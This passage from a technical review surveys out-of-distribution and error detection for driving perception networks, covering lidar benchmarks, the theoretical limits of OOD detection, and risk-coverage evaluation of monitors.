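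Montoya and colleagues also conclude that near objects are easier to confuse with known ones, as in image classification. But nOSE divides by all unknown objects, so it falls automatically when the detector boxes fewer of them. Among the COCO objects that Faster R-CNN boxed, resemblance made little difference to the energy score, which flagged 61% of the near ones, 50% of the far ones and 60% of the farther ones. A score based on the density of internal features flagged 10%, 15% and 86%, which is much closer to the pattern in image classification.

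AUROC does not account for unknown objects that the detector fails to box. On the farther Open Images pictures, the same density score reached an AUROC of 0.977 with Faster R-CNN, yet the system flagged only 3.4% of the labelled unknown objects. The score identified the detector's mistakes very well, but few of those mistakes were boxes around unknown objects.

### Everyday photographs and driving data

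The benchmark tests the same trained networks on the near and far splits, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. The comparison between far and farther is not, because the training set also changes from Pascal VOC to BDD100K, and a network trained on street scenes is then tested on everyday photographs. It may miss a sofa because sofas are unlike cars, or because a living room is unlike a street. Only the farther split involves driving data, so the benchmark does not show how a driving network handles near objects, such as an unusual trailer on an ordinary road.

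RT-DETR is an exception, flagging more of the farther COCO objects (25.0%) than of the near ones (22.8%). Its developers had pretrained it on COCO, so it had already learned to find many of these "unknown" objects. Pretraining does not fully explain this result, because the version for Pascal VOC had the same pretraining and flagged only 6.6% of the far objects. RT-DETR also accounts for most of the apparent advantage of feature-based scores on farther objects. When RT-DETR is excluded, leaving only the two versions of Faster R-CNN, the scores that use the network's final features average about 3% instead of 9%.

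The near split includes forks, carrots and apples because they appear with dining tables, which are a Pascal VOC class, even though these objects do not look like tables. The open-set measures also depend on complete labels, because precision falls when the system correctly flags an unknown object that nobody labelled.

Montoya and colleagues suggest lowering the object detector's confidence threshold so that it draws boxes around more unknown objects, but work on lidar shows that this has drawbacks.

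### Rescaled trucks and rare classes in lidar

Researchers used to add unknown objects to lidar data by pasting them in from simulators or other datasets. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) argued that pasted objects are recognizable as artificial because they don't block the points behind them, and their reflections differ in strength from those of the surroundings.

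Kösel and colleagues instead used real objects from nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. Its standard benchmark ignores several rare classes, so they treated those classes as unknown. They also removed every training scene that contained one, because otherwise the object detector would have learned to treat the rare objects as background. This cut the training data by about 35% but lowered accuracy on known classes only slightly, from 55.6% to 54.1%.

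The validation scenes contain 4,513 unknown objects:

| Class | Objects |
|---|---|
| Things people push or pull, such as wheeled bins | 3,332 |
| Debris | 620 |
| Bicycle racks | 274 |
| Strollers | 131 |
| Police vehicles | 73 |
| Animals | 37 |
| Ambulances | 30 |
| Personal mobility devices | 16 |

The benchmark could in principle compare objects that are near in class to an ordinary car, such as police cars, with objects that are far from it, such as animals. But Kösel and colleagues report only overall scores, and nearly three quarters of the objects belong to one class, so the results mostly describe bins and trolleys. In *Detecting What Matters*, Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) share the objection to pasted objects but point out that this approach limits the unknowns to whatever the dataset labels.

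Kösel and colleagues also needed unknown objects for training, so they made them by distorting known ones. They multiplied an object's length, width and height by separate random factors, usually between 0.1 and 0.5 and sometimes between 1.5 and 3. A car 4.5 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high might become a pillar 1.35 metres long, 0.72 wide and 3 high. They then trained a small additional network to tell distorted objects from real ones, using the object detector's features, box and class scores as input.

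Two years later, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, tried a method that needs no artificial outliers. It trains a small network to match each object's lidar features with CLIP's representation of a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian." An object that matches none of the known classes well counts as unknown. They tested it on two versions of the object detector CenterPoint, one that divides space into small blocks (voxels) and one that divides it into tall columns (pillars). FPR95 is the percentage of unknown objects accepted as known.

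| Score | FPR95, voxels | AUROC, voxels | FPR95, pillars | AUROC, pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 44.6 | 0.89 | 46.0 | 0.90 |
| Energy | 73.8 | 0.82 | 89.2 | 0.79 |
| Normalizing flow | 85.9 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Rescaled objects | 37.0 | 0.89 | 66.7 | 0.84 |
| ALOOD | 37.3 | 0.90 | 38.8 | 0.91 |

Rescaling had the lowest FPR95 with voxels, but its AUROC was no better than that of the simple maximum softmax probability, and it was clearly worse with pillars. The normalizing flow, which had detected fog in whole images very well, ranked last. ALOOD was more consistent but still accepted more than a third of the unknown objects as known.

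Kösel and colleagues write that rescaling struggles when unknown objects differ greatly from known ones. This would again reverse the usual pattern, but it is plausible because a distorted truck still resembles a truck. They also suggest that rescaling benefits from the many small unknown objects in nuScenes. Neither study tests these explanations class by class.

In examples pictured in the 2024 paper, CenterPoint mistook a stroller for a bicycle and several pedestrians, and the OOD detector flagged all the resulting boxes. The detector also flagged a mail delivery truck, which belongs to a known class but looks unlike other trucks. Kösel and colleagues consider this alarm defensible, but it counts as an error under their own rules.

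### Unknown objects that never receive a score

The nuScenes results include only objects for which CenterPoint drew a box close to the true position. In *HD-OOD3D*, Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024) found that 12.9% of the unknown objects in nuScenes had a matching box in their set-up, compared with 45.0% of the known ones. If the 12.9% rate held for every unknown class, the benchmark would score about 580 unknown objects, including five animals.

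They preferred Argoverse 2, a dataset with denser lidar scans, and treated 11 of its rarest classes as unknown. Many of these resemble known classes, such as school buses and articulated buses, which are similar to the known class of ordinary buses. Even so, only about a quarter of the unknown objects had a matching box, compared with half of the known ones.

Soum-Fontez and colleagues then varied the minimum confidence at which CenterPoint keeps a box. In this test, a box matches an object if their centres are within 2 metres of each other. The OOD detector had been trained on labelled examples of the unknown classes.

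| Confidence required | Unknown objects with a box (%) | AUROC | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38.9 | 0.85 | 62.8 |
| Medium (0.3) | 26.2 | 0.89 | 51.1 |
| High (0.5) | 11.7 | 0.91 | 38.7 |

Raising the object detector's threshold makes the OOD detector look better because the difficult objects drop out of the test. AUROC is highest at the high threshold, where 88% of the unknown objects never receive a score. Counting every unknown object, the system flags about 14% at the low threshold, 13% at the medium one and 7% at the high one. Lowering the threshold therefore helps the system flag more unknown objects, but going from medium to low adds only about one percentage point, and the extra boxes bring more false detections.

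These figures are also optimistic, because they rely on labelled examples of the unknown objects, which a manufacturer would not have. Without them, rescaling reached an AUROC of only 0.77 on Argoverse 2. Soum-Fontez and colleagues reached 0.82 by treating the detector's most confident boxes that matched no known object as examples of unknowns. But this requires training scans that contain unknown objects, and they kept five boxes per scan, close to the true average number of unknown objects.

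Taha and colleagues propose replacing object classes with two labels, harmful and harmless. Their object detector labels each object according to whether it lies in a zone ahead of the vehicle. The zone grows with speed and is about 28 metres long at 50 km/h, plus a fixed safety margin. They developed the method in the CARLA simulator. The detector doesn't need to name a fallen balcony or a dead animal, but it still has to draw a box around it.

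### Chairs and buckets on the road

Anomaly segmentation avoids the missing-box problem by scoring every lidar point. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for this task, recorded with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. It has 70 sequences with unknown objects such as chairs, buckets and surfboards. In 68 of them, the team placed the objects on quiet roads. They avoided anything that also appears in the training data, even under a miscellaneous label such as "other object".

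Methods that work well on camera images did very badly on lidar. RbA's average precision (AP) was 95.1% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track but 0.8% on lidar. Part of the reason is that only a few dozen of the roughly 100,000 points in a scan belong to unknown objects. A deep ensemble did best, with 5.2%, although an ensemble had been among the worst methods on the camera benchmark.

The type of error depended on the object's size. Small objects were hard to detect because they were represented by only a few lidar points. The network often classified large ones as pedestrians or vehicles, and in one example it labelled a chair "other vehicle" with high confidence. Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that a familiar setting makes the network more confident, because an object standing on a road is usually a road user.

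Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised AP on the test set to 61.3%. They trained on artificial obstacles made by lifting patches of the road surface into smooth, random bumps. They also adjusted the anomaly score to correct for the training data having far more points from road and buildings than from bicycles.

The table compares their method with three of the original baselines. FPR95 is the percentage of ordinary points that a method flags as anomalous when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones. An object counts as found if the predicted and true sets of points overlap by at least half. The last column is calculated from the published object scores.

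| Method | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) | Objects found (%) | False objects per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5.2 | 58.1 | 16.8 | about 200 |
| Maximum logit | 1.0 | 81.5 | 26.1 | about 2,300 |
| RbA | 0.8 | 100.0 | 24.0 | about 1,400 |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 61.3 | 3.3 | 25.6 | about 40 |

The new method found no more objects than the maximum logit did, but it raised only about one-sixtieth as many false alarms. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method's outlines do not always match the true ones, so it may have detected some of the "missed" objects but outlined them badly. It found 50.5% of the objects in the validation set, twice the share it found in the test set.

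Li and colleagues describe the AP as more than ten times the previous best. They compare it with the original baselines but not with the method that *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) had already tested on STU.

Most of the gain came from the artificial bumps. Training with unlabelled street furniture, such as bins and parking meters, as the outliers gave an AP of 2.1% on the validation set, compared with 67.1% for bumps alone and 74.2% for the full method. The bumps resemble the test objects in that both rise from the road surface. STU's staged scenes offer little evidence about objects that don't, such as a load hanging from a lorry.

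The scores also cover only objects within 50 metres that return at least five lidar points, although the team labelled objects up to 150 metres away. A vehicle travelling at about 70 km/h can stop within 50 metres if it immediately brakes at the 4 m/s² used earlier.

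## The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Nearly all the detectors described so far measure either how uncertain a network's label is or how unusual its internal features are, and treat a high value as a sign that the input comes from another distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measure is a reliable proxy and that better scores cannot fix this. They tested image and text classifiers and mention driving only in passing.

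### Near and far results on photographs

Much of the evidence that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect comes from image classification. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on several sets of photographs. The table gives the AUROC of four scores. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
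|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| GradNorm | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Zhang and colleagues chose the near and far images for the two CIFAR sets by content. Near images show other objects, such as bottles and apples, and far images show digits, textures or whole scenes. The gap in performance between near and far images is small on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 three of the four scores did slightly worse on the far images.

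ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say what resembles them. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the test sets by how well detectors performed on them, with the difficult sets in the near group. The large gap between the near and far groups on ImageNet is partly a result of this choice. It shows that most detectors struggle with the same sets, but not that those sets are hard because they resemble the known classes.

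The October 2025 version of *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (Demirel, Fumero and Locatello, 2024) gives newer figures. Its score uses the angle between an image's features and the boundaries between classes, measured from the average of the training features. Averaged over nine ImageNet classifiers, it accepted 38% of the far images and 67% of the images in the two near sets, which OpenOOD also uses. With the best classifier, it still accepted 57% of the near images. Demirel and colleagues warn that comparing the near and far figures can mislead, because they see recognising something completely new as a different problem from deciding how much variation around a known class is acceptable.

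### Features that training never needed

A detector can measure how unusual an input's features are or how confident the model is in the known labels, but neither is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution. Li and colleagues looked for cases where this difference matters.

In one experiment, a network was trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks until it labelled about 95% of them correctly, and was then shown dogs. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks by fur or by the outline of an animal, so the task doesn't require it to learn a feature that separates cats from dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

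A second network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Dogs look very different from trucks to a person, so this failure does not fit the pattern in which inputs close to the training data are harder to detect than distant ones. Detection depends on whether the features the network happened to learn distinguish dogs from trucks.

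Confidence can also be low for images of classes the network was trained on. Many ImageNet photographs contain several known objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so low confidence in the single correct label is reasonable. Li and colleagues tried to separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, and the AUROC was only around 0.6. On a street, a distant vehicle that could be a car or a truck causes the same problem.

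### The oracle test

Li and colleagues then estimated the best result that any feature-based detector could achieve. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ordinary images from those of unknown images, using labels for both. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would not have those labels. If the oracle cannot separate new images from the two groups, their features are indistinguishable. Li and colleagues call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 the irreducible error.

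The error shrinks slowly as networks grow. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest DINOv2 model still had an error above 5%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means even the oracle accepts about 25% of the unknown images at the usual threshold.

"Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary through feature space, and a curved one might do better. The oracle also did much better than the detectors a developer could use. With the same DINOv2 model, the best of four confidence scores accepted 45% of the unknown images.

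Li and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to irrelevant features. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unknown object shifts one of them by 5. A detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC of almost 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums the squared deviations of all 1,000 features. For ordinary images it averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, so the extra 25 from the shifted feature is small compared with the normal variation, and the AUROC drops to about 0.65.

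To measure this effect, they reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combinations, choosing the number that worked best on the unknown images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But in one network, the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of unfamiliar plants and animals. A developer therefore can't choose the right combinations without knowing what the unknown objects will be.

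### More data, outliers and an extra class

Epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would reduce, seems better suited to the task than plain confidence, but Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as training data accumulate, even if none of the new data resemble the unknown input.

Suppose a weight in the network's last layer has a standard deviation of 1 after 100 training images. This uncertainty typically falls with the square root of the number of images, so after 10,000 it is 0.1. For an unknown object with a feature value of 5, the uncertainty in the class score falls from 5 to 0.5, although the object is as unfamiliar as before. Li and colleagues saw this effect in a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, detection worsened and approached that of a network without an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

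The experiment varied only the last layer, on top of fixed features. In a full network, some weights may respond only to patterns that never occur in the training data, and more of the same data would not determine those weights. Separately trained networks could therefore still disagree about a camel. This makes the argument more convincing for last-layer methods than for the deep ensembles tested on street scenes.

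Zhang and colleagues found that outlier training, which shows the network some unknown objects in advance, helps mainly when the test objects resemble the training outliers. On CIFAR-100 it raised the AUROC on near images from 0.80 to 0.88, but one of the two near sets was similar to the outliers. On far images the AUROC rose only from 0.78 to 0.81.

Li and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with and without outliers and tested both versions on known classes whose appearance had changed, for example through noise, blur or fog. Outlier training lowered accuracy by more than 10%. A network trained to give low confidence on a wide range of unusual images may also give low confidence on a car in fog.

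Adding an "anything else" class did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. They cite automated driving as a field where the unknown objects differ every time, so no set of examples can represent them.

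### Why likelihood is not enough

A generative model learns the distribution of the training images and estimates how probable a new image is under it. This seems to address the right question directly. Li and colleagues' objection follows from Bayes' rule, which can be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{ID})}$$

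The model supplies only $p(x \mid \text{ID})$. Without some assumption about $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$, the odds could have any value.

A simple example illustrates the problem using single numbers instead of images. Ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unusual ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector fits a bell curve of the same width to the ordinary data and flags values with a low likelihood under that curve. The correct curve, centred on 0, gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the centre far to the left makes the curve fit the ordinary data very badly but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the detector then rates the larger of any two values as more unusual. If the unusual values were centred on −2 instead, the same change would lower the AUROC to 0.08. The best detector therefore depends on where the unusual values lie, which cannot be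 learned from the ordinary data.

Likelihood also depends on details that may be irrelevant. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. An accurate model therefore assigns every dog a much lower likelihood than any cat, which doesn't help identify animals that are neither.

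Their experiments show the same conflict. When they worsened the fit of Gaussian clusters to ImageNet features, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. The normalizing flows that best fitted the face photographs they were trained on were not the best at detecting images of other things. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise, failed badly on textures after training on ImageNet but did fairly well on unfamiliar plants and animals.

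The best monitors for fog and snow in Keser and colleagues' tests were also normalizing flows, although they worked on a foundation model's features. This result is consistent with the argument of Li and colleagues, who accept that likelihood can work for some shifts. But a developer should not choose a flow by how well it fits ordinary streets, because the flow that fits them best may not be the best monitor.

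### Training without labels

If labels lead a network to ignore useful features, training without labels might preserve them. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that this can fail completely. They assume that an image consists of two statistically independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The training task depends only on $x_1$, while the labels that define what is unknown depend only on $x_2$. They also assume that training produces the most compact features $z$ that still suffice for the task. Then

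$$I(x_2; z) = 0$$

where the mutual information $I$ is zero if one quantity reveals nothing about the other. Any information about $x_2$ would make the features larger without helping the task, so training discards it. No score computed from $z$ can then detect a new label. Yang and colleagues call this "label blindness".

For example, a network may learn without labels to match differently cropped and coloured copies of the same photograph. With portraits, it can match the copies by recognising the face and may never learn to distinguish expressions. A detector built on its features would then miss an unfamiliar expression.

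Real networks rarely discard everything they don't need, and the two parts of an image are seldom fully independent. Yang and colleagues therefore add the weaker result that the lowest possible error rate rises as the features contain less information about the label. They tested it with what they call adjacent OOD detection, randomly setting aside a quarter of a single dataset's classes as unknown and training on the rest. Known and unknown images then share the same source and style, and may even show the same face. The table gives AUROC averaged over three random splits.

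| Method | Training labels | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Yes | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Matching altered copies, Mahalanobis | No | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Predicting rotation, Mahalanobis | No | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Redrawing with a diffusion model | No | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| CLIPN, best variant for cars and food | Captions only | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

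CLIPN builds on CLIP. Yang and colleagues attribute its uneven results to the captions it learned from. These often name a car's make and model, but they also use "angry" for pictures without a face, such as a clenched fist.

Labels clearly helped, but the network trained with them still accepted 81% to 89% of the unknown images at the usual threshold. This fits Li and colleagues' example. Labels make a network learn the features that separate the known classes from one another, but an unknown class may differ from them in other features.

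### What ordinary data can teach a detector

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022) examines whether any method could learn to detect OOD inputs from ordinary data alone. It won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Fang, Li and colleagues extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

In their set-up, a learning method receives labelled examples of the known classes and returns a classifier $h$, which gives each input either a known label or the label "unknown". If a share $\alpha$ of the test inputs is unknown, the classifier's overall error is

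$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on known inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its error on unknown ones. The task counts as learnable if a single method gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error as the training data grow. It must do so at the same guaranteed rate for every permitted pair of known and unknown distributions, and for every value of $\alpha$.

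The first impossibility result concerns distributions that overlap, so that the same input could be known or unknown. A smudge of ten grey pixels might be a distant car or a distant trailer of an unknown type. The proof takes four steps:

1. The training data contain no unknown inputs, so the method returns the same classifier whatever $\alpha$ is.
2. That classifier must approach the lowest possible error on known inputs, in case there are no unknown ones, and the lowest possible error on unknown inputs, in case nearly all are unknown.
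3. A classifier that never says "unknown" can be perfect on known inputs, and one that always says it is perfect on unknown inputs. Both lowest errors can therefore be zero.
4. No single classifier can achieve both, because it must either accept or reject the smudge.

Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even without the overlap. It applies to classifiers of limited complexity, which include neural networks of a fixed size. They assume that the classifiers can accept infinitely many different inputs as known, and that for every input at least one available classifier would reject it. For standard fully connected networks, the task is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but this doesn't help a developer in practice, because the number of possible colour images of Cityscapes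 size has about 15 million digits.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, dropped the limit on complexity and the requirement of a guaranteed rate. OOD detection was still impossible when they assumed only that known and unknown inputs do not overlap. Any finite set of training images is consistent with infinitely many pairs of known and unknown distributions, and an input very close to a training image is known under some pairs and unknown under others.

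Their positive result requires every unknown input to lie more than a fixed distance $\tau$ from every known one. A detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training image and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and it rejects fewer and fewer known ones as the training set grows. This can take an enormous number of images. Dividing each feature into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two features but $10^{512}$ for 512 features, the length of the shortest feature vectors in Keser and colleagues' tests. Real images fill only a tiny part of that space, which is presumably why nearest-neighbour detectors work at all.

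The gap explains the near and far pattern better than the ImageNet results do. There is no gap between foggy and clear images, because fog can thin gradually. There may be one between a camel and the known classes, but only in features that keep them apart. The dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment had no gap.

These results all concern the worst case. They show that no detector can be guaranteed to work for every kind of unknown input, so Fang and colleagues advise designing different detectors for different situations. The results do not predict how well a particular detector will find mattresses on German roads. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data are better behaved than the theorems assume.

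### Replies to the argument

Li and colleagues show that the proxies can fail, but a proxy can still be useful if it isn't reliable everywhere. They recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but their example with the two bell curves shows that any such estimate needs assumptions about the unknown inputs.

Richer pretrained features are the most practical answer. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a classifier built on DINOv2 beat an ordinary one of the same size on both near and far images. Demirel and colleagues tested three networks with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes. Pretraining lowered the share of images accepted from the far sets by 5 to 16 percentage points and from the near sets by 2 to 9.

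As in BRAVO, some of the "unknown" classes may have been part of the pretraining. Li and colleagues report that detection of ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, from which the test classes were drawn. But SSB-hard, one of the near sets in Demirel and colleagues' tests, also comes from ImageNet-21K, and pretraining lowered the share of its images that were accepted by only 2 to 4 points. Pretraining on a class evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag it. Earlier exposure to a class such as camels is a legitimate advantage for a vehicle.

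Other sensors can pick up differences that camera features miss. A grey box on grey asphalt may hardly change a camera image's features, but a lidar measures points above the road surface. Given enough data, adding lidar features to the oracle test could raise the best achievable AUROC but not lower it. A real detector could get worse, because a second sensor also adds irrelevant features. The driving tests described so far score camera images and lidar scans separately, so they don't show how much combining them would help.

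A third reply is that a detector need not catch harmless shifts. Li and colleagues partly agree and would often prefer a network that copes with mild changes in appearance to one that flags them. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on such changes, counting altered images of known classes as ordinary. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on near images fell from 0.76 to 0.61 because the detector confused altered images with unknown classes. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 54%, so some of the alarms were for images it had misclassified.

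### Which steps carry over to driving

The reasoning about unneeded features applies to any network trained to separate a fixed list of classes. A segmentation network can learn to separate the 19 Cityscapes classes without learning what distinguishes a camel from a horse. Driving tests have produced failures that fit this reasoning, such as a lidar network confidently labelling a chair on the road "other vehicle".

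An unknown object in a street scene lies on a road or in front of a building, so a detector can use the contrast with its surroundings. The photographs in the classifier experiments lack this clue. RbA uses the contrast when it flags pixels that no class covers, which may help explain its high scores on road obstacles. The classifier experiments may therefore make such obstacles seem harder to detect than they are. They also don't cover the most common failure in Montoya and colleagues' tests, in which the object detector never drew a box around the unknown object.

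Fog requires a separate argument because it doesn't change the classes. Li and colleagues object that when a network is designed to cope with changes in appearance, its output shows little sign of them. Similarly, DINOv2's stable features may have kept Keser and colleagues' monitors from detecting fog. The objection applies less to a separate monitor whose features change strongly in fog.

Other steps in the argument still need to be tested on driving data. An oracle trained on the features of a segmentation network would show whether missed obstacles are indistinguishable from road and cars in those features or whether the score fails to separate them. Measuring accuracy in fog before and after outlier training would show whether the loss of more than 10% also occurs in street scenes. Repeating the ensemble tests with increasing amounts of driving data would show whether epistemic uncertainty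 about unknown objects decreases.

An adjacent test is harder to arrange. Kösel and colleagues came close by treating rare nuScenes classes as unknown, but they did not choose the classes at random. They removed every training scene that contained an unknown object. A random choice would sometimes include cars, which appear in almost every street scene, so removing those scenes would leave too little data.

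## Detecting the model's errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

A vehicle needs to detect when its perception network is wrong, and unfamiliar input is only an indirect sign of error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it stops rather than by how well it recognises data from another source.

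### The scope of a model

Let $f$ be a network, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of all possible inputs and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer for input $x$. The scope of the model is the set of inputs that it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect monitor accepts every input in $\mathcal{D}_f$ and rejects the rest. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. The scope is specific to each network, so two networks trained on the same streets can have different scopes.

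OMS detection is a way of testing monitors that doesn't require a new kind of score. For example, researchers can test whether the energy score separates two datasets, or whether it separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Testing it on errors takes little extra work, because researchers usually have labelled images and can run the network on them.

Guérin and colleagues consider their definition unambiguous, and it is for a classifier. But for an object detector, someone still has to decide how closely a box must fit the object and whether a missed bird counts as much as a missed pedestrian.

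### Where unfamiliar input begins

To show how arbitrary the OOD label can be, Guérin and colleagues brightened the photographs in CIFAR-10 step by step. A network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. This decline has no clear point where OOD begins. At a factor of 2, the images look different, but the network still classifies about four in five correctly.

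Another possible rule is to call a set of images OOD once the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This rule is clear, but it can't determine whether a single image is OOD.

The same figures show that a perfect OOD detector would achieve little. Suppose half the images in a test are original and half are brightened, and the detector rejects every brightened image and accepts every original one.

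| Brightness factor | Errors stopped | Correct predictions among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 88% | 55% |
| 4 | 91% | 38% |

The results in both columns are worst for the mildest change. The undetected errors are the network's mistakes on the original images, so better detection of near-OOD inputs would not by itself produce a good error detector.

### What a perfect OOD detector lets through

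Guérin and colleagues tested how well OOD detection catches a model's errors, using 27 OOD datasets. They paired each of three collections of small images with three sets of new classes, three changes in appearance (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks. In most of the tests with new classes, a perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the errors made by the two networks tested. It missed a larger share in the tests with appearance changes and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

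The 7% depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. If a network classifies 93% of 10,000 ordinary images correctly, it makes 700 errors. Adding 10,000 images of unknown classes adds 10,000 errors, and a perfect OOD detector misses only the original 700, or 6.5% of the total. With only 100 unknown images, the detector catches 100 of the 800 errors and misses the other 700, or 87.5%. Unknown objects are rare on most roads, so the test with 100 unknown images is more realistic.

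The choice of test also changed the ranking of six real monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, fits the smallest possible boxes around the training images' features and rejects anything outside them. It caught clearly the largest share of errors, but this did not show in the OOD results.

Guérin and colleagues improved this monitor slightly by leaving out training images that the network had misclassified. One network got only 127 of 50,000 wrong, but a few outliers can make a box much larger. Across all the tests, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

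*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar case. It compares methods from four research fields that aim to catch a classifier's failures, and finds that maximum softmax probability did best overall. It also calls the term "near OOD" misleading when it refers only to new classes that resemble known ones, because a slightly blurred picture of a known class is even nearer and most OOD tests omit it. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also reports that no advanced score consistently beat softmax confidence, and that success at OOD detection did not reliably predict success at catching misclassifications.

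### Risk and coverage

A monitor that rejects everything lets no errors through, so a fair test must also count what it rejects. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the standard definitions. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the monitor accepts an input and 0 if it rejects it, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)] \qquad\qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

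Coverage is the share of predictions that the monitor accepts, and risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. Suppose a monitor ranks ten predictions from most to least trustworthy, and the fifth, ninth and tenth are wrong.

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Wrong ones accepted | Risk | Wrong and accepted, as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |
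| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. A stricter threshold does not always lower the risk. When the number of accepted predictions drops from eight to five, the monitor discards three correct predictions and keeps the wrong one, so the risk rises from 1/8 to 1/5.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under this curve as a single measure of quality. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that one confident mistake can dominate the area, and proposes the quantity in the last column instead. That quantity cannot rise when the threshold gets stricter.

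### Risk limits on four driving datasets

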